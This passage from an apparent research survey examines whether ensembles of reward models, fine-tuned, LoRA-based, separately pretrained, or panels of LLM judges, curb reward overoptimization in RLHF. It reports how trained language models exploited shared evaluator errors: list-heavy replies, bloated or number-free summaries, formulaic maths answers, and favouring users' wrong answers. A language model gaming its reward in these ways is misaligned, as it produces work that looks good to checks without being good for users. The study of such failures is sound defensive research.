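At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 problems, but every rule failed to pick a correct answer on most of those 44. No rule was reliably better than the mean. The three rules at the bottom of the table beat it by one problem, with a 95% interval from two problems worse to five better.

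The differences in overstatement were clearer. After removing the constant part of the error on each problem, using all five evaluators reduced overstatement by about 0.11 compared with the average single evaluator, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Covariance weighting did about as well as the mean, while the minimum, the standard deviation penalty and CARE all overstated more, which is surprising for rules that aim to prevent overstatement. One likely reason is that the minimum and the penalty are noisier than the mean, and noisier scores have larger errors at the top of the ranking.

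Eisenstein and colleagues found similarly small differences in best-of-n. With their largest separately pretrained reward models and 64 candidate summaries, the selected summary beat one from the original model 90.0% of the time with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. Single reward models averaged 85.3%. With their smallest reward models, the minimum and the standard deviation penalty did slightly better than the mean on summarization, so conservative rules may help more when the evaluators are weak.

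Besides its single task and weak writer model, Afrin and Shihab's audit has only 120 test problems, so it could easily miss a modest advantage for one of the rules. Three of the five evaluators were versions of the same small model, DeBERTa, which limits how much any rule could gain from combining them. The audit's search was also fairly mild, with 32 candidates. Coste and colleagues searched through as many as 12,500, and with noisy training labels the mean overoptimized while WCO and UWO did not.

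## Ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Evaluator ensembles rely on their members making different errors. A fine-tune ensemble takes the least compute to build. A developer copies one pretrained language model several times and trains each copy as a reward model on the same preference data. The copies differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial values of the new layer that produces the score and the order of the training data.

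*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a convergence rate for averages of reward models, assuming that the models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. Fine-tuning runs with different seeds fit this assumption. But averaging does not remove errors that the pretrained model or the data cause in every run, so an ensemble of fine-tunes can reduce only the part of the error that varies between runs, and the size of that part has to be measured.

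### Five small reward models and a reference model

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. They used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large reward model stands in for human judgment.

1. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions.
2. A reference model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, scored both responses, and the higher score decided which one counted as better.
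3. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels, because human labellers disagree with each other about that often.
4. They trained five reward models on all the labels with five different seeds. Most experiments used models of 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion.
5. They optimized the 1.4-billion-parameter model against the ensemble's combined score, and the reference model judged the results.

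The reward models predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out labels correctly. All five members were trained on the full dataset, including the same flipped labels, because training on less data made them worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead trains each member on a different subset. It applies the worst-case rule to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A member's score for a response is based on how much more likely training has made that response.

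### Results with best-of-n

The widest search in the study generated and scored 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. Even then, worst-case scoring (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted scoring (UWO) did not overoptimize, while mean scoring did when the labels were noisy. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, all three methods improved final quality over an average single reward model, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong.

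These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the scores' arbitrary zero point. The paper's win rates, which do not depend on it, are the share of prompts on which the reference model scored the ensemble's result above the result from a single reward model. The table shows the win rates for noisy labels, with λ = 0.5 for UWO.

| Method | Reward model size | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
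| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For the 44-million-parameter models, the gain of about 75% corresponds to a 58% win rate, where 50% would mean no difference. The mean did nearly as well as UWO in best-of-n, so most of the benefit there came from averaging five models and little from penalizing disagreement. The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, the mean of five was no better than a single model, while UWO won 59% of the time.

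The clean-label runs are a weak test of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing it with clean labels, even for single reward models. With noisy labels they did observe it, but only for some seeds. In one set of five models, the one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer who kept only the model with the lowest held-out loss could therefore have kept one that overoptimized. This favours ensembles over choosing a single model, and shows that the seed changes which errors a search can exploit.

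Adding a fourth ensemble member improved the results noticeably over three, while a fifth usually added little. Ensembles also kept their advantage over single models with larger reward models, with more training data and with 35% of the labels flipped.

### Results with reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the study used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training language models on a reward. WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. The ensemble runs stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

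The main comparison used the KL weight that gave each method the best final quality according to the reference model. A developer has no such model and would have to guess the weight. A wrong guess does less harm with the cautious rules, which matched or beat the average single model at every weight in the study.

The variance between the five members' scores helps explain the results. When the language model trained against the mean on noisy labels, this variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. Training had moved towards responses that some members rated much higher than others, as one would expect if it was exploiting individual members' errors. With UWO, the variance rose by only about 20%. This is weaker evidence, because UWO penalizes variance directly and would keep it low even if the responses were bad for some other reason.

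WCO did not stop overoptimization without a KL penalty, which shows the limit of seed diversity. Because WCO uses the lowest score in the ensemble, it overrates a response only when every member does, so reinforcement learning probably found responses that all five members overrated.

### What a reference model can and cannot show

The experiment measures how much an ensemble's scores differ from the reference model's, so it can reveal errors the five small models made in learning the reference model's preferences, including errors all five share. Errors in the reference model itself go undetected, because all five models learn them from its labels and its scores are used as the measure of quality.

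The flipped labels are also easier for ensembles to handle than real labelling errors would be. If the reference model prefers response A, a labeller who errs at random 25% of the time still prefers A three times out of four. The labels remain right on average, and the harm comes from reward models fitting some of the wrong ones, which can differ from seed to seed. Human errors are less random. As *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) points out, tired or confused labellers fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness. Every ensemble member learns the errors this causes.

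One example in the study shows that a model can avoid overoptimization and still give wrong answers. The prompt asks for the closest airport to Seattle. After training against a single reward model, the language model names Seattle-Tacoma and then repeats several times that it is a major hub, a typical sign of overoptimization. The answers trained with WCO and UWO name the same airport without the repetition, but the WCO answer puts it 43 miles away and the UWO answer 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of the centre, so the repetitive answer, at 10 miles, is closer to the truth. This is only one sample, but reward models this small probably cannot check such facts, whatever their seed.

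Members trained on the same data may also make the same errors on responses unlike that data, as Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They tested a single reward model and classed a response as unfamiliar if it contained a word or word fragment that would not have occurred at that point in the training data. The reward model picked the better of two responses 75.9% of the time for familiar responses and 58.1% of the time for unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unfamiliar responses grew as the language model was trained. To avoid the problem, Dai and colleagues' method gives the lowest possible value to any step that makes a response unfamiliar.

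### Cheaper ways to get several opinions

Five reward models need five times the memory and computation of one. Larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization, so a developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between five small models and one large one. Three methods are designed to keep the benefit of an ensemble with less memory and computation by using only one full-sized model.

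| Method | What varies | What runs for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Scoring layer's starting values, data order | Every model in full |
| LoRA ensemble | Small add-on matrices | One shared model, once with each add-on |
| Last-layer uncertainty | Only the final scoring layer, in theory | One model and a short calculation |
| Weight averaging | Data order, training settings, starting checkpoint | One model |

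### LoRA ensembles

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the weights of a pretrained model unchanged and trains a small correction to them. In a given layer, the model uses W + BA instead of the weight matrix W, where A and B are thin matrices. Across all layers, these matrices often contain less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. An ensemble needs to store one copy of W and a separate A and B for each member.

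Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members were too alike for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the members' A matrices. It stacks the matrices vertically and computes the nuclear norm of the result, which is the sum of its singular values. A large nuclear norm, relative to the overall size of the entries, means the rows point in many different directions.

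Suppose two members each have an A matrix with a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the stacked matrix has singular values √2 and 0, and dividing their sum by the matrix's overall size, √2, gives 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training that favours a higher ratio pushes the members' weights apart, but members with different weights can still overrate the same responses.

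The direct gains in accuracy were small. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one fully fine-tuned reward model predicted 68.5% of human preferences, an ensemble of five ordinary LoRA members predicted 71.0%, and an ensemble of five diversified members predicted 72.0%. With a model of about 330 million parameters, the figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%, so the diversified ensemble was no more accurate than the ordinary one.

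The extra term improved the uncertainty estimate more. With ordinary LoRA members, uncertainty rose steeply early in reinforcement learning, while the responses were still good, and then hardly distinguished those responses from the later, overoptimized ones. With diversified members, uncertainty rose gradually throughout training.

Zhai and colleagues then subtracted the average uncertainty seen so far from the members' standard deviation, and subtracted a multiple of the result from the mean score. In a summarization task, training against the mean of the diversified ensemble still led to significant overoptimization, which the penalty eliminated. This again suggests that taking the mean is not conservative enough for reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too conservative towards good responses that are slightly unusual. In their question-answering task,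 the reference model had 3 billion parameters and the reward model had 7 billion. They chose the smaller model as the reference because it had been trained on more data, but it is a doubtful measure of true quality.

According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles that share everything except the final layer. This fits the idea that ensembles work better when their members can differ more.

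### Uncertainty from the last layer of one model

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how uncertain these final weights are. If e is the embedding of a new response, their measure is

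uncertainty = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

Here b is a constant, and M is the sum of eeᵀ over the embeddings e of all the training responses, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty is low when the training data contain many responses similar to the one being scored.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the training data contain 99 responses with embedding (1, 0) and one with embedding (0, 1). If the identity matrix is multiplied by 1, M has 100 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is then 0.1b for a new response with embedding (1, 0) and about 0.71b for one with embedding (0, 1).

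In ordinary linear regression, the same formula gives the spread of predictions over all the weights that are plausible given the data. The method therefore resembles an ensemble with unlimited members that differ only in their final layer. The formula does not account for important information missing from the embedding or for a bias that runs through all the labels. The 99 familiar responses keep their low uncertainty even if labellers misjudged every one of them.

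The proof behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) criticizes such assumptions as restrictive. In a test, the measure still rose as the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model drifted away from those of a 13-billion-parameter reference model. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, roughly comparable in total size to the single reward model, tracked the drift less well, particularly in summarization. Using five such models did not fix this.

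Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on real human preferences, penalizing each response for its uncertainty. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the results together, because GPT-4 alone favoured answers based on their position. In summarization, the last-layer penalty beat the penalty from the 3-billion-parameter ensemble on 64% of prompts and lost on 26%. On dialogue data, it won on 39.5% and lost on 31%.

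Their full method, AdvPO, is less cautious than WCO, which can use a different member's low score for each response. AdvPO looks for the single plausible final layer that is worst for the language model's responses as a whole, relative to a set of reference answers. It beat a five-member LoRA ensemble on 84% of summarization prompts and 65.5% of dialogue prompts. Part of the advantage comes from the reference answers, since AdvPO without them lost to the full version on 74% of summarization prompts. The inventors of AdvPO ran these comparisons, although they tried two versions of the LoRA ensemble and reported the better one.

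### Averaging the weights of several reward models

Ramé and colleagues fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, then average their weights before scoring to produce a single evaluator. The models are trained on the data in different orders and with slightly different settings. They can also start from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network, because the two may store the same abilities in different weights. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have weights similar enough for averaging to work, and Ramé and colleagues found that the averaged network is at least as accurate as its members are on average. The method requires shared pretraining, so it cannot combine reward models whose errors differ because they were pretrained differently.

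Their theory explains how averaging weights can differ from averaging scores. It uses a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns to use feature j with probability p.

1. A run that learns the feature includes it in both layers, and a run that does not learn it includes it in neither.
2. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p, since that is the share of runs that use it.
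3. Averaging the weights treats each layer separately, so the feature has strength p in the first layer and p in the second. The score multiplies the two, which gives p².

A feature that 90% of runs learn gets a weight of 0.81, while one that 20% learn gets 0.04. The ratio of their weights thus rises from 4.5 to about 20. This helps if the rare features are accidents, such as details that let one run memorize a wrong label. A bias that every run learns keeps its full weight.

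An experiment with 25% of the training labels swapped agrees with the theory. The weight average of two models reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the average of their scores did. It was also more accurate on summaries from other language models, but by less than about one percentage point.

Larger effects appeared in reinforcement learning on summarization. A language model trained against a weight average of reward models beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging more members delayed the collapse in quality but did not prevent it. Ten members delayed it longer than six but did not reach a higher peak quality, possibly because the four extra members were less accurate. The language model that judged these comparisons had also produced the training labels, a weakness shared with Coste and colleagues' design. Weight averaging also did better under a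 separately pretrained reward model, used as a second check.

The score-averaging ensemble in these experiments had only two members, to limit computation. A weight average of two models beat it in a fair comparison. Weight averages of six and ten models also beat it, but those results don't show whether they would beat a score-averaging ensemble of the same size.

### Evidence from larger models

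Coste and colleagues asked others to repeat their study with larger language models and other datasets. No dedicated replication with larger reward models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Later papers mostly use the ensembles as baselines. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for instance, compares several methods, including five-member ensembles with all three rules and a weight average of six models.

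Zhang and colleagues come closest to a test at larger scale, but they trained language models only against the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models, and their main comparison does not include a single reward model of the same size. They left models of around 70 billion parameters to future work. The clearest evidence for fine-tune ensembles therefore still comes from reward models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Earlier findings also suggest that different random seeds provide too little diversity. Afrin and Shihab recount that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. They also recount that Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences in pretraining help more than differences in fine-tuning.

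## Ensembles pretrained separately and the errors they still share

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), ensemble disagreement did not help choose which comparisons to label, even though the members differed in training data as well as seed. For each member, a comparison had a 50% chance of counting twice and a 50% chance of not counting at all, so any two members had only about half of their comparisons in common. Gleave and Irving suspected that disagreement did not help because the members shared pretraining.

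Testing their suspicion requires pretraining several models from scratch, which takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google did this in 2023. They compared rules for combining scores and also asked whether reward models make more varied errors when their pretraining differs.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The team used T5, a Google language model that learns by restoring deleted pieces of text, and pretrained it five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions of each size differ only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web pages each version read. The samples differed because no run was long enough to cover the whole collection.

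They then fine-tuned every version five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks:

- summarizing Reddit posts, using human choices between two summaries
- replying as a helpful assistant, using human choices between two replies
- summarizing news articles accurately, using texts labelled for entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another

This produced 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five models with different pretraining.

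The team used two evaluators to approximate true quality. One was the largest T5 model, fine-tuned on the same data as the smaller ones. Because its errors might resemble theirs, the team also prompted PaLM 2, another Google language model, which had not seen the preference data. PaLM 2 compared each pair of answers eight times in each order, and the team used the majority verdict.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

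The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so a developer would have had no reason to choose one over another. On Reddit summaries, for example, the 3-billion-parameter models picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models agreed much less when choosing among newly written answers. The table shows how often two of them picked the same one of 16 answers. Random picks would match 6% of the time.

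| Reward model size | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time at every size. This is an example of underspecification, in which the training data do not determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, so models that perform equally well in testing can behave differently in use. The effect of pretraining seems to weaken with size, since the gap between pairs with different pretraining and pairs with the same pretraining was smaller, though still present, for the largest models.

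Scores are better evidence of error than disagreement about the winner, since two different choices could both be good. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The apparent overstatement is therefore 0.25 by the first comparison and 0.53 by the second. For the two smaller sizes, models with the same pretraining revealed less than a third of the overstatement that differently pretrained models revealed. Even 0.53 is probably too low, since models with different pretraining can also share errors.

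Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. At intervals, the team sampled five summaries per post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings were less similar for models with different pretraining.

### What separate pretraining gains

Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models in best-of-n. The table gives the share of prompts on which the largest T5 model rated the selected answer above one from the original model. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

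| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (best of 64), 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies (best of 32), 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

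Separate pretraining added 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points to the fine-tune ensemble's result. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. Its ratings were significantly higher for pretrain ensembles than for fine-tune ensembles on summaries, but the difference on replies was not significant.

The rule for combining scores made little difference on summaries but mattered somewhat more for replies with the largest models. There, the pretrain ensemble's win rate was 81.6% with the mean and 79.2% with the minimum, while a fine-tune ensemble reached 80.5% with the mean. Using the minimum instead of the mean therefore lowered the pretrain ensemble's win rate by 2.4 points, more than the 1.1 points that separate pretraining added when both ensembles used the mean.

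The same table also shows how the ensembles compare with a single larger reward model. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models have more parameters in total than one 3-billion-parameter model, but they did no better on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on replies. Five 220-million-parameter models did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model on both tasks, by a wide margin on summaries. The reference model is itself a large T5, which may favour the larger reward models, but these results give a developer with a fixed budget little reason to prefer several small models.

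Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-64 does, and overoptimization became visible there. The team varied the weight of the KL penalty and trained each model roughly to convergence. The next table gives the average score from the largest T5 model for summaries, for runs with reward models of 770 million parameters and the mean rule.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
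|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the weakest penalty, quality fell for the single model and the fine-tune ensemble but kept rising for the pretrain ensemble. With 220-million-parameter reward models, however, the pretrain ensemble's result also fell, from −0.34 to −0.82, although the single model's fell further, from −0.46 to −1.78. With 3-billion-parameter models, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same at the weakest penalty (2.37 and 2.36), well above the single model's 1.73. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the T5 model, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can make the results look better than they are.

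### Errors that every member rewarded

These scores don't show what the trained models learned to write. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore looked for dramatic changes in the answers and found five that ensembles did not prevent.

In the dialogue task, about 8% of the replies in the human data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected replies. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the model's replies were lists when the reward came from any one of three members of a five-member pretrain ensemble, or from the ensemble as a whole. The other two members apparently rewarded lists less, but including them in the average did not prevent the increase.

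After training, the model's Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but the summaries they preferred were much shorter than the model's.

News summaries changed in the opposite direction, becoming shorter and including fewer numbers. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to score well on accuracy because it avoids getting them wrong. Both summarization tasks trained a T5, which became too wordy under one reward and too brief under the other, so the rewards must have caused the difference. Ensembles brought only small improvements on the news task, and separate pretraining hardly mattered, probably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

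### Why the members extrapolate alike

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to where the errors occur. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for inputs close to the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data. Training against a reward model moves the outputs far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

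Suppose five reward models are trained on summaries of one to four sentences, in which longer ones are slightly better. They estimate the value of an extra sentence at 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points. These estimates are reasonable for ordinary summaries, and the models barely disagree. The language model then writes a summary with 30 extra sentences. The five models add between 2.4 and 3.6 points for the extra length, with a mean of 3.0, although the summary is useless.

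Disagreement grows with length in this example, but too slowly to help. The variance for 30 extra sentences is 0.18, so uncertainty-weighted scoring with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.09. Adding a sentence would keep raising the penalized score until the summary was 500 sentences too long. Worst-case scoring also fails, because even the lowest-scoring model adds 0.08 points per sentence. Separate pretraining would help only if it changed the direction in which some members extrapolate, and the five failures suggest that it often doesn't.

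They suggest that future methods should directly measure how far an output is from the training data. Such a method could penalize the 30-sentence summary even though all the reward models score it highly.

### Why the verdict differs from the earlier one

Coste and colleagues tested only fine-tune ensembles, and had found that these practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n, and in reinforcement learning once they added a small KL penalty. Much of the difference comes from the labels. Their label errors were random flips, while human preferences also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every reward model learns.

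The studies also measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues used the reference model that had supplied their labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as a second evaluator and examined the outputs themselves. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained to convergence at each KL weight, whereas Coste and colleagues measured quality against KL divergence during training, which can miss how good a fully trained model would be at the same divergence.

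Still, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single models. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests stopped at 64 candidates, compared with 12,500 in the earlier study. Eisenstein and colleagues also used automatic evaluators instead of human judges, and such evaluators can contradict each other. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An ensemble's measured benefit could depend heavily on which reference model a study uses.

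### Values inherited from the pretrained model

The five versions of T5 had the same architecture and the same source of text. Pretrained models from different companies differ far more, and so may the reward models built on them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma.

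The reward models scored many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half of them about the worst thing instead. The answers came from a psychological dictionary with two categories. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

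Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On the positive questions, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. The effect size was medium.

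The reward models also differed in their preference data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the pretrained models themselves. They used the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β). The formula also works in reverse. If one model gives an answer probability p and another gives it probability q, the second looks like a version of the first trained with the reward

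r = β log(q/p) + a constant for the prompt

This lets one ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw formula gives far too much weight to answers that neither model would ever write. An answer with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in one model and 10⁻¹² in the other gets a log ratio of about 18, while an answer that goes from 1% to 60% gets only 4.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which brings the first answer's score to practically zero and the second's to about 1.25.

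With the smallest Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of all 85,517 possible answers and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally increased with model size. Versions of the models without instruction training showed the same split between agency and communion words, so the difference existed before anyone collected preferences.

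### Training on identical preference data

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. In the main run, both models learned from about 77,000 human preferences, and the researchers saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but never closed.

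Training on a different collection of preferences made little difference, but training on more preferences helped, and the gap between Gemma and Llama largely disappeared at around 100,000 comparisons. A third model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, preferred communion words even more strongly than Gemma did, and the gap between it and Llama remained after 106,000 comparisons. Reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, but that group's method deliberately preserves some of the pretrained model's abilities, which may preserve its biases too.

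These runs used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might have erased more of the difference. One-word answers are also a narrow test, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not clearly an error. But the runs do show that reward models trained on identical preference data can end up with different preferences, and that these preferences depend on pretraining as well as on the people who labelled the data.

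### Ensembles within a family and across families

Five reward models built on Llama share any errors they all inherited from it, and no rule for combining their scores removes those errors. Averaging the models' weights instead of their scores has the same weakness. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a weight average of reward models that started from the same initial model, using preference data that led reward models to favour biased answers. The averaged model also scored biased answers above unbiased ones, and both best-of-n and reinforcement learning increased the bias.

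Mixing families turns some of this shared error into individual error. As an invented example, suppose each evaluator's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is common to all language models, 0.3 is common to one family and 0.6 is individual. Five evaluators from one family then have a correlation of 0.4 and an effective number of 1.92, and even an unlimited number from that family would reach only 2.5. Five evaluators from five families have a correlation of 0.1 and an effective number of 3.57. The benefit depends on how the shared error divides between the family part and the common part. Afrin and Shihab's tests don't show the real division, because both of their two-member ensembles were pairs of DeBERTa models.

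When model families are biased towards different values, the average of a mixed ensemble also depends on which families the developer includes. An ensemble with one Llama, one Gemma and one Qwen member would lean towards communion because two of its three members do. A different selection could change that lean without any change in people's preferences.

Some biases appear across model families. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested two Gemma-based and two Llama-based reward models, all trained on the same preference data. They rewrote answers to add a single feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and compared which version people and the reward models preferred. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. These figures are averages over the four models, so they don't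 show that each model erred on the same answers, but they suggest that an ensemble trained on the same data could share these biases. They then retrained the models on examples in which the rewritten answer loses, and disagreement with people across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Adding more evaluators could not provide this correction.

Other biases differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared five, including three Skywork models that share a training procedure but have different base models. On mathematics problems, an older DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers, while several newer models penalized them, even when the wordy answer was correct and the shorter one wrong. Averaging such models would cancel part of the length bias but not the penalty for admitting uncertainty, because all five scored a wrong answer higher when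 it expressed no doubt.

All five also favoured the user's wrong answer in a substantial share of cases, even on questions they could otherwise get right.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% |
| Allen Institute, Llama base, 8 billion | 58% |
| Skywork, Qwen base, 0.6 billion | 43% |
| Skywork, Llama base, 8 billion | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen base, 8 billion | 24% |

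The two Llama-based models of the same size differ by 27 percentage points, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by only 7, even though one is based on Llama and the other on Qwen. For this bias, the training procedure and data seem to matter more than the pretrained model. An ensemble that varies only the pretrained model could therefore miss the more useful variation.

How well an ensemble of the five would do also depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors were independent, all five would favour the wrong answer together about 1% of the time, and worst-case scoring would be very effective. If the errors fell on the same questions, this would happen 24% of the time, and worst-case scoring would be of limited use.

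A training experiment suggests that evaluators from four developers made overlapping errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on school mathematics by asking other models whether each solution was correct and rewarding it according to how strongly they favoured "Yes". With a single evaluator, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the answers of the Qwen model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made training smoother at first, but accuracy collapsed in the same way as the model found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. The experiment tested only the average, so a stricter rule might have blocked solutions that one evaluator rejected. Including the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts substantially reduced the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

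## Panels of language-model judges from different developers

Reward models built on the same pretrained model share some of its errors. Judges from different companies might share fewer errors, because their architectures and training methods differ and their training data differs at least partly. Panels also take little work to set up, since a developer writes a prompt instead of training several reward models. Whether a panel satisfies the first premise depends on how often its judges make the same mistakes.

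### The case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when most automatic evaluations relied on GPT-4 alone. Their panel consisted of three smaller models from different companies, Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The panel's verdict was the majority vote. The table shows agreement with human annotators on three question-answering datasets, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

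| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. However, GPT-4 was a weak judge on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that it relied on its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel's lead over its best member was small, and Haiku alone did better on HotpotQA.

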